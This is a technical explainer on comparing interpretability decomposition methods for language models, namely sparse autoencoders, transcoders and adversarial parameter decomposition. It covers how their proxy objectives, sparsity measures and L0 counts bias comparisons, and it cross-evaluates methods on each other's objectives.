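# Comparing interpretability methods trained on different proxy objectives

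## Decomposition methods and the objectives that stand in for interpretability

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain how a trained neural network computes its outputs, in terms of parts small enough for a person to understand one at a time. These parts are not known in advance, so researchers look for them with decomposition methods, which split a network's activations or weights into many parts, few of which are active on any one input. Researchers fit these methods by gradient descent, which requires an objective that a computer can calculate, and nobody knows how to calculate interpretability. Each method therefore minimizes a proxy objective, a measurable substitute for interpretability, which is usually reconstruction error combined with some pressure to keep few parts active. The methods are hard to compare because their proxy objectives differ, and a score that matches one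 method's objective will tend to favour that method.

Most of the work concerns language models. A language model takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Its weights are the numbers learned during training, arranged in matrices. Its activations are the numbers it computes from a particular input using those weights. In a transformer, the usual architecture, each layer has an attention block, which moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at a single position. Both add their results to a running sum called the residual stream. A neuron is one coordinate of the activation vector inside an MLP.

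### Features, neurons and superposition

Neurons are sometimes natural parts to study. Some neurons in image classifiers, for example, respond to curves and little else. Such neurons are rarer in language models. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, and a unit that responds to one thing monosemantic.

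The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature is, roughly, a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in Arabic script". On the usual hypothesis, each feature has its own direction in activation space, and an activation vector is a sum of these directions, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present. A space of $n$ dimensions has at most $n$ mutually perpendicular directions but exponentially many that are almost perpendicular, and superposition uses these to represent the extra features. Because the directions are not exactly perpendicular, reading along one feature's direction also picks up a little of the others. This interference is small if features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, because few of them are then present at the same time.

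In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that small artificial networks can store more features than they have dimensions. They trained one network to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were dense, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity, it stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon.

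*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives an even smaller example that shows why reading the features back takes a nonlinear step. Two features are each on independently with probability $p$, and both are stored in the single number $h = f_1 - f_2$. A decoder that reads positive values as the first feature and negative values as the second makes a mistake only when both are on, which happens with probability $p^2$. It explains a fraction $1 - p/(1-p)$ of each feature's variance, or about 99% when $p = 0.01$. The best linear decoder explains half, however sparse the features are.

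Neurons can become polysemantic without superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that if two orthogonal features are rotated 45 degrees relative to two neurons, both neurons respond to both features, even though the feature directions don't overlap. Bricken and colleagues give another example, in which a single neuron is either on or off and four mutually exclusive features each predict a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the model's loss is $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3$, about 0.8. If it fires for two, the loss is $\ln 2$, about 0.7. Training for prediction therefore favours the polysemantic neuron even when activity is as sparse as it can be, which is part of why the group stopped trying to build models with monosemantic neurons and started decomposing ordinary models after training.

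### Three families of methods

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rebuilds an activation vector from a few learned directions. It takes an activation vector $x$ and computes

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}},$$

where $\sigma$ is a function such as the ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. The entries of $z$ are the SAE's latents, and there are usually many more of them than entries in $x$. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that one latent contributes to the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. In the original recipe, training minimizes

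$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1 .$$

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error, and the right-hand term is the sparsity surrogate, a penalty on the summed size of the latents. The number $\lambda$ sets their relative weight. Bricken and colleagues used this objective to train SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on 8 billion activation vectors from the 512 neurons of a one-layer transformer. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham and colleagues (2023) found that SAE latents scored as far more interpretable than neurons, random directions or the directions from two classical statistical methods, although the advantage shrank in later layers and almost vanished in the last one. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) likewise describes many of the features found since as substantially more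 monosemantic than neurons.

An SAE describes what an activation vector contains and leaves open how the network computed it. A transcoder is a sparse model that predicts a layer's output from its input. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, gave it the same encoder and decoder as an SAE but a different target: $x$ is now the input to an MLP, and the reconstruction has to match that MLP's output. This is the per-layer version. In the cross-layer version, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used to trace computations through a model, a latent reads the residual stream at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The reconstruction at layer $\ell$ then sums contributions from every layer up to it:

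$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'},$$

with $a^{\ell'}$ the latents that read at layer $\ell'$. These models are large. The per-layer transcoders in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) have 163,840 latents each. How far their latents differ from the neurons they replace is still under discussion: *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) carries the subtitle "Many Transcoder Features Are Neurons in Disguise".

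Parameter decomposition splits the weights themselves. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of subcomponents,

$$W \approx \sum_{c} u_c v_c^{\top},$$

each of which is a matrix of rank one. Such a subcomponent measures how much of the direction $v_c$ is present in the incoming activation and writes a proportional amount of $u_c$. There may be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, which leaves room for superposition. A separate small network, the causal importance function, assigns every subcomponent a number $g$ between 0 and 1 on every token. At $g = 0$ it should be possible to remove the subcomponent, wholly or in part, without changing the model's output, and at $g = 1$ it should not. Sparsity here means that most of these numbers are zero. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, introduced the most developed version, adVersarial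 Parameter Decomposition (VPD), which trains subcomponents to preserve the output even when an adversary picks which unneeded ones to remove. They used it to split 24 weight matrices of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters into 38,912 subcomponents, of which about 10,000 stayed in use.

| Family | Takes in | Rebuilds | Keeps sparse |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | An activation vector | The same vector | Latents |
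| Per-layer transcoder | An MLP's input | That MLP's output | Latents |
| Cross-layer transcoder | The residual stream at each layer | MLP outputs at that layer and later ones | Latents |
| Parameter decomposition (VPD) | Weight matrices and the activations they act on | The matrices, as a sum, and the model's final output | Subcomponents with causal importance above zero |

Bushnaq and colleagues argue for working on weights because a transcoder has a different functional form from the network, which makes its account hard to relate to the objects that do the computing. The line between the two families is less sharp than this suggests. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) describe a weight component by what it reads, what it writes and a gate that determines when it is active. They show that a transcoder is a special case of this scheme. They also stress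 that a weight matrix can be decomposed in many ways, and that the weights alone do not determine which decomposition corresponds to mechanisms the model uses.

### Why interpretability is not itself the loss

No list exists of the features that a language model really uses. If we had one, we could train a decomposition method in the ordinary way, by penalizing every departure from it. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, gives the lack of such a list as the reason why evaluating SAEs is harder than most evaluation in machine learning. The definition of a feature is also unsettled. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions and worked with the idea of a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, which they admitted was slightly circular.

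Bricken and colleagues looked for a single number that would show whether an SAE was working, but reported finding none that was satisfactory. They had hoped that the best SAE would minimize the total information needed to describe the autoencoder and the data together. This total did not generally track how interpretable the latents seemed, and runs with hundreds of latents active at once could do better on it than much sparser runs. They ended up using manual inspection, statistics on how often latents fire, reconstruction error and toy models with known answers.

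If features are sparse and superposed, a sparse reconstruction is a sensible place to look for them, and a large reconstruction error means that something has been left out. But a decomposition can be sparse and accurate without finding the right parts. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* gives an example from a toy network that computes Boolean functions by a known route. A cross-layer transcoder can replace a computation of several successive steps in this network with a sum of single-step shortcuts, and common sparsity penalties can push training towards this solution. The transcoder then gives the right output but lacks mechanistic faithfulness, the property of reproducing how a network computes its output as well as the output itself.

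### The common measures

Reconstruction error is the squared distance between a target vector and its reconstruction, averaged over many tokens. It weights a direction by how much the activations vary along it, which can differ greatly from how much that direction affects the model's output. Shi and colleagues cite an example from Braun and colleagues (2024), in which an ordinary SAE devoted 593 latents to the neighbourhood of one high-variance direction. Disturbing that direction barely changed the model's output, except at the first token. An SAE whose training also took account of the model's output devoted two latents to the same neighbourhood.

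Loss degradation measures the effect on behaviour. One runs the language model with the reconstruction inserted in place of the original activations or weights, and records how much its cross-entropy loss rises, that is, how much worse it predicts the next token:

$$\Delta_{\text{CE}} = \text{CE}_{\text{with reconstruction}} - \text{CE}_{\text{original}} .$$

The model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed has a loss of 2.71. When they kept only the subcomponents with causal importance above zero on each token, the loss rose by 0.23 to 2.94. This is a substantial degradation, because the original model had already reached a loss of 2.94 after 11.8% of its training compute. Some studies instead report "loss recovered", which rescales the degradation so that a score of zero corresponds to deleting the activation. Some of these studies delete the activation by setting it to zero and others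 by setting it to its average, so their percentages are not comparable.

L0, the average number of active units per token, is the common measure of sparsity, although latents and subcomponents are different kinds of unit and there is more than one defensible way to count them. Almost any method can lower its reconstruction error by using more active units, so a single pair of error and L0 values is little use for comparing methods. Researchers instead train each method at several sparsity settings and plot error or loss degradation against L0. The best values a method reaches form its sparsity-reconstruction frontier. One method dominates another if its frontier has lower error at every L0.

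Mean max cosine similarity compares two sets of directions, for instance the true directions in an artificial data set and those that an SAE has learned, or the results of two training runs. For reference directions $f_1, \dots, f_n$ and learned directions $d_j$ it is

$$\text{MMCS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{j} \frac{f_i \cdot d_j}{\lVert f_i\rVert\,\lVert d_j\rVert}.$$

A value of 1 means that every reference direction has an exact counterpart. The measure is lenient because it does not penalize spurious learned directions and lets several reference directions share the same counterpart. Enlarging the learned set can therefore raise the score but never lower it. Chanin uses a stricter variant that pairs the directions one to one before averaging.

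### The fairness problem

A decomposition method combines four choices. The first is the form of decomposition, such as directions in activation space or rank-one pieces of a matrix. The second is the reconstruction target, which can be the activation at one site, the output of a layer, or the output of the whole model. The third is the sparsity surrogate, and the fourth is the training procedure, which covers everything from the data to the optimizer. Researchers mostly want to compare forms, for example to learn whether subcomponents are better parts than transcoder latents, but they can only score the four choices together.

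Suppose method A minimizes a quantity $M$ in training, method B minimizes something else, and we rank both by $M$ at equal L0. If A scores better, its parts may fit the network better, or B's parts might have scored just as well if B had been trained on $M$. Either would explain A's lead, so we can't tell from the ranking which is true.

The end-to-end SAEs of Braun and colleagues show how much the training target alone can matter. They have the same form as ordinary SAEs but are trained to minimize the change in the model's output distribution. According to Shi and colleagues, they raised the model's loss by less than 45% as much as the baseline did at matched L0. This smaller rise does not necessarily mean that they find better parts. The version trained on the output alone found different latents when the random seed changed and routed the computation differently, which would be surprising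 if it had located the network's true features.

The comparison between VPD and transcoders has the same structure, but here the forms differ too. Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLPs of their model at once and plotted loss degradation against L0, and VPD dominated both kinds of transcoder. VPD trains on the divergence between the model's original output and its output after ablation, which differs from loss degradation, but lowering one generally lowers the other. The transcoders were trained on squared error at each layer, using only activations from the intact model. When every MLP is replaced, each later layer receives inputs that contain the errors of the earlier ones, which layerwise training does not prepare the transcoders to handle. Bushnaq and colleagues concede that this makes the comparison "arguably" somewhat unfair to the transcoders. A ranking by squared error at each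 MLP's output would favor the transcoders, since VPD's reconstruction losses depend only on the final output.

The choice of sparsity measure can also bias a comparison. Some SAEs directly fix the number of active latents (L0), while others penalize the latents' total size and so control L0 only indirectly. A plot against L0 is therefore closer to the training objective of the SAEs that fix the count. A method that does badly on its own objective has clearly failed at something, but a win on that objective is only weak evidence that the parts it finds are interpretable. A win on a rival method's objective is much stronger evidence.

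## How sparsity is counted, and why the counts disagree

Most papers report sparsity as L0, the number of active units, but gradient descent cannot minimize L0 directly. Raising a latent from 0.30 to 0.31 leaves the count unchanged, so L0 has zero slope almost everywhere. Decomposition methods therefore train on a sparsity surrogate and report L0 afterwards. Different surrogates can rank two codes for the same activation in opposite orders. L0 counts are also hard to compare when the units differ in size, as latents and subcomponents do.

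### The surrogates

The L1 penalty, $\lambda\sum_i |z_i|$, has a useful slope, but it charges for how large a latent is as well as for whether it is active. Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, derive the common SAE encoders from a small optimization problem that makes the difference easy to see. Let $u$ be the value that the encoder computes for one latent before any sparsity pressure, and choose $z \ge 0$ to minimize

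$$\tfrac{1}{2}(u - z)^2 + \lambda R(z).$$

If $R(z) = z$, as in L1, the best choice is $z = \max(u - \lambda, 0)$. If $R(z)$ is 1 for an active latent and 0 for an inactive one, as in L0, the best choice is $z = u$ when $u$ exceeds $\sqrt{2\lambda}$ and $z = 0$ otherwise. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the L1 rule turns 3 into 2.5 and 0.6 into 0.1, while the L0 rule keeps 3 unchanged and sets 0.6 to zero.

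Researchers call the L1 rule's subtraction shrinkage. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, by Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, measured it with a ratio that equals 1 when reconstructions are the right size on average and falls below 1 when they are systematically too small. The ratio was below 1 for SAEs trained with L1, and it fell further as $\lambda$ rose. Scaling the latents back up afterwards does not fully fix this, because the penalty also distorts the directions the SAE learns. The paper's gated SAE uses one part of the encoder to select the active latents and another to estimate their sizes. Applying L1 only to the selecting part brought the ratio back to about 1.

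L1 also depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. Halving a latent and doubling its decoder direction leaves the reconstruction unchanged but halves that latent's penalty. Two remedies are to hold every decoder direction $d_i$ at length 1 or to penalize $\sum_i z_i \lVert d_i \rVert_2$, which this rescaling does not change. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations* (Dorrell, 2026) shows that both remedies have the same optimal solutions up to scaling.

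The penalties $\sum_i |z_i|^p$ with $0 < p < 1$ lie between L1 and L0. A latent of size 4 adds four times as much to the penalty as a latent of size 1 under L1, twice as much at $p = 0.5$, and 1.15 times as much at $p = 0.1$. Lowering $p$ brings the penalty closer to a count of nonzero latents but makes optimization harder.

A TopK encoder keeps the $k$ largest values on each token and sets the rest to zero, so its loss needs no sparsity term. Every token gets the same number of latents, whether it is a comma or a rare technical word. BatchTopK, used for most of the experiments in *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025), keeps the $bk$ largest values across a batch of $b$ tokens, so $k$ is only an average. After training, one fixed threshold replaces the selection across the batch so that a token's code doesn't depend on the other tokens in its batch.

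Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, found a way to train on L0 itself. Their encoder applies the function

$$\text{JumpReLU}_\theta(u) = \begin{cases} u & \text{if } u > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

with a separate threshold $\theta$ for each latent, and their loss is $\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_0$. On any single token, a tiny change in $\theta$ usually does nothing. Averaged over many tokens it does have an effect, because raising $\theta$ switches the latent off on the few tokens where $u$ lies just above it. The training procedure estimates this effect from tokens whose $u$ falls in a narrow window around $\theta$. It raises the threshold when those borderline activations are worth less than $\lambda$ in reduced error, and lowers it when they are worth more. The sparsity penalty acts only on the thresholds, and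 the other parameters learn from reconstruction error alone.

VPD penalizes causal importances instead of activations. For a batch of $N$ tokens, Bushnaq and colleagues add up the importances $g_{c,t}$ of each subcomponent $c$ and minimize

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_c \Big[\, s_c + \tfrac{1}{2}\, s_c \log_2(1 + s_c) \Big], \qquad s_c = \sum_{t=1}^{N} g_{c,t}^{\,p}.$$

The first term is a penalty of the $p$ family. The exponent starts at 2, where optimization is easy, and falls steadily to 0.4 by the end of training. An importance of 0.1 adds 0.01 to the penalty at the start and 0.40 at the end, so training leaves small importances in place early on and removes them later.

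The second term penalizes frequent use. A batch in this training run holds 32,768 tokens. If one subcomponent is fully important on half of them, the logarithm is about 14 and the penalty per use is $1 + 7 = 8$. If two subcomponents share those tokens equally, the penalty per use is 7.5. The first term alone would be the same in both cases. Bushnaq and colleagues added the second term because a rank-one matrix can hold the weights of two unrelated circuits. In some decompositions, they saw subcomponents that seemed to do one job when the input pointed along the reading direction $v_c$ and a different job when it pointed the opposite way.

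### Two codes for one vector

A small example shows how far the surrogates can disagree. Take the vector $(1,1,1)$ and a dictionary of five unit vectors: the three basis vectors, $a = (3,2,2)/\sqrt{17}$ and $b = (-2,-1,-1)/\sqrt{6}$. The basis vectors rebuild the target exactly with coefficients 1, 1 and 1. The pair $a$ and $b$ also rebuild it exactly, with coefficients $\sqrt{17}$ and $\sqrt{6}$:

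$$(3,2,2) + (-2,-1,-1) = (1,1,1).$$

The second code is sparser by L0, with two active units against three, but the first is sparser by L1, at 3 against $\sqrt{17} + \sqrt{6} \approx 6.57$. The vectors $a$ and $b$ point in almost opposite directions (cosine similarity $-0.99$), so their large contributions mostly cancel, but L1 counts both coefficients in full. For the first code, the sum $\sum_i |z_i|^p$ is 3 at every $p$. For the second, it is 3.60 at $p = 0.5$ and 2.52 at $p = 0.2$, and the ranking switches near $p = 0.35$.

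VPD's exponent stops at 0.4, just above the switching point, but this reversal cannot happen in VPD because it requires coefficients larger than 1, and causal importances never exceed 1. VPD's penalty can still rank cases differently from L0 when some subcomponents have small causal importances. At $p = 0.4$, the penalty's first term totals 1.19 for three subcomponents with importance 0.1, which is less than the total of 2 for two subcomponents with importance 1, even though L0 is higher for the three.

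*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) points out that several codes can represent the same activation equally well even when the dictionary is fixed, and that finding the best code with a limited number of active units is NP-hard in general. An SAE's encoder only approximates that search, using one matrix multiplication and a simple nonlinearity. The reported L0 is therefore the L0 of the code the encoder produced, and a sparser code may exist. Codes become unique if every small group of dictionary vectors is nearly orthogonal, so that a code and its reconstruction have about the same squared length. The pair $a$ and $b$ fails this condition because the code has squared length 23 and the reconstruction has squared length 3.

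### Which properties a sparsity measure should have

The disagreement is older than SAEs. In *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, Hurley and Rickard (2008) tested fifteen measures against six criteria, four of which come from economists' work on unequal wealth. By this analogy, a vector is sparse when a few entries account for nearly all of its total magnitude, much as wealth is unequal when a few people own nearly all of it.

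| Criterion | Requirement | L0 | L1 | $p<1$ | Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin Hood | Moving value from a larger entry to a smaller one lowers sparsity | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Scaling | Multiplying all entries by a constant changes nothing | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Rising Tide | Adding a constant to all entries lowers sparsity | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cloning | Joining the vector to a copy of itself changes nothing | No | No | No | Yes |
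| Bill Gates | Once an entry is large enough, increasing it further raises sparsity | No | No | No | Yes |
| Babies | Adding a zero entry raises sparsity | Yes | No | No | Yes |

The vectors $(0,1,3,5)$ and $(0,2,3,4)$ show why L0 and L1 both fail the Robin Hood criterion. The second is more evenly spread, yet both have three nonzero entries and both sum to 9. Only the Gini index meets all six criteria. For $N$ entries sorted from smallest to largest it is

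$$1 - 2\sum_{k=1}^{N} \frac{c_{(k)}}{\lVert c \rVert_1}\cdot\frac{N - k + \tfrac12}{N}.$$

Over the five dictionary vectors of the earlier example, the index is 0.40 for the code with three units and 0.65 for the code with two. A higher number means sparser, so the index ranks the second code as sparser, as L0 does. The index ignores overall scale, so the second code's large cancelling coefficients do not lower its score.

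Under the Babies criterion, adding a zero to a vector should make it sparser. L0 passes only because Hurley and Rickard count the zeros. SAE researchers count the nonzero entries, and adding a zero doesn't change that number, so their L0 is not adjusted for the number of latents in the dictionary.

Interpretability probably does not require all six properties. By the Robin Hood criterion, a code with one strong and one weak latent is sparser than a code with two latents of medium strength, but it is not obviously easier for a person to read. The criteria are more useful for showing what changes when one measure replaces another. Moving from L1 to L0, for instance, removes the dependence on scale and any difference between a faint latent and a strong one.

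### The data geometry that suits each encoder

Choosing a surrogate usually means choosing an encoder too, and the encoder limits the regions of activation space where a latent can be active. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) derives the shape of these regions. With a ReLU or JumpReLU encoder, a latent is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it can respond exclusively to one concept only if such a boundary separates that concept from all the others (linear separability).

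With TopK, a latent is active only if it is among the $k$ largest, so its activity also depends on the other latents. The regions where a latent is active are unions of high-dimensional pyramids, which suit concepts that differ in angle. But TopK activates the same number of latents on every input, so it suits data in which all concepts occupy the same number of dimensions.

Language models seem to violate both conditions. Some concepts occupy a single direction, while the days of the week lie on a circle in a two-dimensional subspace. Some features depend on an activation's magnitude as well as its direction, and a flat boundary cannot isolate a band of magnitudes. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs can use more latents for concepts with more dimensions, but they need concepts to be linearly separable. TopK SAEs can handle some concepts that no flat boundary separates, but they use a fixed number of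 latents per input. Hindupur and colleagues tested these predictions on artificial data and real activations and found that SAEs missed concepts that did not fit their encoder's assumptions. Two SAEs with the same L0 and the same error may therefore have found different concepts.

Zhu and colleagues note that latents cannot be negative in any of the three encoders, so a concept with two poles, such as male and female, takes two latents. The second latent does not increase L0, because only one of the two is active at a time. Subcomponents do not have this restriction, because the product of an activation with $v_c$ can be positive or negative.

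### Why equal L0 is not equal complexity

Latents and subcomponents also contain different numbers of weights. The model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed has a residual stream of width 768 and MLPs of width 3,072. A per-layer transcoder latent has one vector that reads from the residual stream and one that writes to it, so it has $768 + 768 = 1{,}536$ weights. An MLP subcomponent connects the residual stream to the MLP's neurons or the neurons to the residual stream, so it has $768 + 3{,}072 = 3{,}840$ weights. A first-layer latent of a cross-layer transcoder has one reading vector and four writing vectors, one for each layer, so it also has $5 \times 768 = 3{,}840$ weights. A last-layer latent writes only to its own layer, so it has 1,536.

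Bushnaq and colleagues responded by plotting their results under three counts. The first is active units per module, where a module is a layer's encoder for a transcoder and a single weight matrix for VPD. The second is the number of units that contribute to rebuilding one MLP's output, which adjusts for the two weight matrices VPD splits in each MLP and for cross-layer latents from earlier layers. The third is the total number of active parameters.

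Suppose that each method has 16 active units per module in this four-layer model. The three counts then come out as follows.

| Method | Units per module | Units per MLP output | Active parameters in all four MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-layer transcoder | 16 | 16 | 98,304 |
| Cross-layer transcoder | 16 | 40 on average | 172,032 |
| VPD | 16 | 32 | 491,520 |

An L0 of 16 thus means five times as many active weights in VPD as in a per-layer transcoder. The cross-layer transcoder is the least sparse of the three when counted by units per MLP output, because 64 latents contribute to the last MLP's output. VPD's lead in the original comparison held under all three counts.

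The methods also differ in what it means for a unit to be active, which parameter counts leave out. A transcoder latent is active when its own value is above zero, whatever happens to its contribution later. A subcomponent is active when the causal importance function predicts that the model's output needs it. Bushnaq and colleagues note that a subcomponent can interact strongly with the activations and still have low importance, because later computation suppresses its effect. They expect more interactions than causally important ones, so counting subcomponents the way latents are counted would probably give a larger number.

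Researchers also have some freedom in choosing the importance cut-off, and a stricter one lowers L0. The model's loss was 2.94 when only subcomponents with importance above 0 were kept, 2.95 with a cut-off of 0.1, and 3.02 with a cut-off of 0.5, so raising the cut-off from 0 to 0.1 hardly changes the loss.

The parameter count includes part of the encoder that selects a transcoder's active latents, because the encoder's reading vectors are part of the latents. A separate transformer selects VPD's active subcomponents, and the count includes none of it. This transformer has a residual stream 2,048 wide and takes the inputs to all 24 weight matrices. Leaving it out is reasonable if the list of active subcomponents is the explanation and the transformer is only a tool for finding it. But the count for VPD is too low if a person also needs to understand why a subcomponent is active on one token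 and not another.

### Description length as a common currency

Counting bits offers a way to price units of different kinds on one scale. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, treated an SAE as a code for sending activations to someone who already has the decoder. Each active latent costs $\log_2 D$ bits to name it among the $D$ latents in the dictionary and $B$ bits to state its value. The description length per token is then at most about

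$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 D).$$

Unlike L0, description length grows with dictionary size. MDL-SAE, named after the minimum description length principle, was a proposal to compare SAEs with the same reconstruction error and choose the one with the shortest description.

For an SAE on GPT-2 with 25,000 latents, an L0 of 65 and 7 bits per value, the formula gives 1,405 bits per token. Sending the 768 original activations at the same precision takes 5,376. A dictionary with one entry for every possible sequence of 128 tokens has an L0 of 1. Ayonrinde and colleagues calculate 13,993 bits for it, but they multiply the 7 bits by the 1,999 needed to name an entry. Their formula adds the two, which gives 2,006. The SAE still has the shortest description, though by a much smaller margin, and it is the only one of the three that loses information.

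On images of handwritten digits, the SAE with the shortest description learned pen strokes that many digits share. Sparser SAEs with larger dictionaries learned nearly whole digits, and denser ones learned small fragments.

The two measures also disagree about feature splitting, in which an SAE replaces a general latent with several specific ones. Suppose that features $A$ and $B$ each occur on 10% of tokens, independently of each other. An SAE can give each its own latent, or it can use three latents that never fire together, for "$A$ only", "$B$ only" and "both". The three-latent version always has the lower L0, here 0.19 against 0.20, but its description is longer, at 0.954 bits per token against 0.938. If $A$ and $B$ still each occur on 10% of tokens but occur together on 8%, splitting also shortens the description, to 0.69 bits from 0.94, because "both" is now common enough to justify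 its own latent.

L1 can also produce splitting. Dorrell proves that in an SAE that is optimal under the L1 objective, no latent fires only when another latent is active. Such an SAE therefore cannot contain both a latent for base64 text and one for digits within base64 text, even if the network represents that hierarchy.

Description length has been hard to use for choosing L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso object that it requires SAEs with nearly equal reconstruction error, and that changing L0 at a fixed dictionary size changes the error. It is also hard to use for comparing SAEs with parameter decomposition, because the two methods describe different things. An SAE's description of a token lists the active latents and their values. VPD's description lists the important subcomponents, along with their weights if the reader doesn't already have them. Naming the 205 subcomponents active on an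 average token, out of roughly 10,000 in use, takes about 2,700 bits, and sending their weights would take far more.

Bushnaq and colleagues ran into this choice when they grouped subcomponents into larger components. The cost that they minimized is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} s_i\,\big(\log_2 k + \alpha\, r_i\big),$$

where $k$ is the number of components, $s_i$ is the number of tokens on which component $i$ is important, and $r_i$ is its total rank. The logarithm is the price for a reader who already has the whole dictionary and needs only the name of each component. The second term is the price for a reader who sees one token in isolation and must receive the weights.

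The best grouping depends on $\alpha$, which sets the balance between the two readers. With 10,000 components, two equally frequent rank-one components that each appear on half of the other's tokens should merge if $\alpha$ is below about 6.6. At 90% overlap, the threshold rises to about 60. Bushnaq and colleagues did not tune $\alpha$ carefully because they found most subcomponents interpretable without grouping.

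They also question whether either description is the right one to minimize. They ultimately want a short account of the computation, including the nonlinear steps through which subcomponents interact. A short list of the weights involved is only a proxy for that, because a few weights can interact in complicated ways. They know of no general measure of how simple a subcomponent's computation is. Totals in bits can be compared across methods only after someone has decided what the reader needs to know and what the reader already has.

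### Setting L0 too low or too high

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that any given data has a correct L0, and that an SAE forced below it learns the wrong directions. This challenges the assumption used so far, that a lower L0 is better when reconstruction is equal. They built artificial activations from five orthogonal features, each present 40% of the time, so the true L0 was 2. The first feature was positively correlated with the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five. They then started another SAE at the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. It drifted away, and the latents for the other four features each picked up a positive component of the first feature. When they made the correlations negative, the component was negative.

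The drift happens because mixing lowers the reconstruction error. If the limit on active latents leaves no room for a feature that is present, the latent for another feature can add the amount of the missing feature that usually appears alongside its own. In a larger test with 50 features and a true L0 of 11, they set L0 to 5 and compared a trained SAE with one built from the true directions. The trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73, and the correct one had 4.88. They also proved that when L0 is below the true value, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the error. A researcher who chose between SAEs by plotting error against L0 would therefore reject the correct one.

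Too high an L0 also causes mixing, but on artificial data many latents stayed correct, whereas too low an L0 damaged all of them. The damage from a low L0 was also harder to undo. An SAE whose L0 fell from 20 to 11 during training found the right features, but one whose L0 rose from 2 to 11 did not fully recover.

The true L0 is unknown in a real language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose measuring the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of decoder directions, which should rise when many latents have absorbed the same features. On the artificial data, this average was lowest at the true L0. On SAEs with 32,768 latents for Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, it jumped once L0 fell below roughly 200. The SAEs also did best at around that L0 on sparse probing, which tests whether a few latents are enough to detect a known property of the text. Many published SAEs, including some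 for large models, have an L0 below 100.

The evidence for an L0 near 200 is weaker than the evidence that L0 can be too low. For one layer of Gemma, the average stayed almost flat over a wide range of L0, and it is recommended mainly for ruling out values that are clearly too low. There may also be no single correct L0, since at 750 some latents in Gemma seemed to fire too often and others too rarely. JumpReLU SAEs degraded less than BatchTopK SAEs at high L0, perhaps because each latent has its own threshold.

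If the right L0 depends on the data and on the unit, comparing two methods at equal L0 can put one near its right value and the other well below it. Bushnaq and colleagues trained their transcoders with between 8 and 64 active latents per layer. Nobody has established how many features a layer of that model uses on a typical token, so the sparser transcoders may have had too few active latents to represent those features separately.

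## Scoring each method on the other's objective

Even with an agreed way of counting active units, two methods trained on different objectives will each tend to look better on its own objective. Cross-evaluation exposes this bias by scoring every method on every method's objective, including those it was not trained on.

### Filling in the table

The comparison holds the network, the data and the level of sparsity fixed, because changing any of them can shift all the scores at once. Each training objective is written as a score that can be computed for every method. In the resulting table, $E_{ij}$ is the score of method $i$ on objective $j$, where lower is better, so $E_{ii}$ is a method's score on its own objective. If method A scores lower than method B on both objectives, A's choice of objective does not fully explain its lead. If each method leads only on its own objective, the scores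 are not grounds for preferring either method's parts.

Scores on different objectives may have different units, such as squared error for one and divergence between output distributions for another. One remedy is to divide each score by the best score that any method reaches on the same objective:

$$R_{ij} = \frac{E_{ij}}{\min_k E_{kj}} .$$

A value of 1 then means the best method on that objective, and 2 means twice the lowest error.

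To compare the methods overall, a researcher has to reduce each method's row of scores to a single score. The best score suits a researcher who knows exactly how they will use a decomposition and can train for that use. If they expect to remove or edit parts in ways that nobody planned for, the worst score is more suitable. To use an average, they have to guess how often each situation will come up.

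### SAEs trained on activations or on outputs

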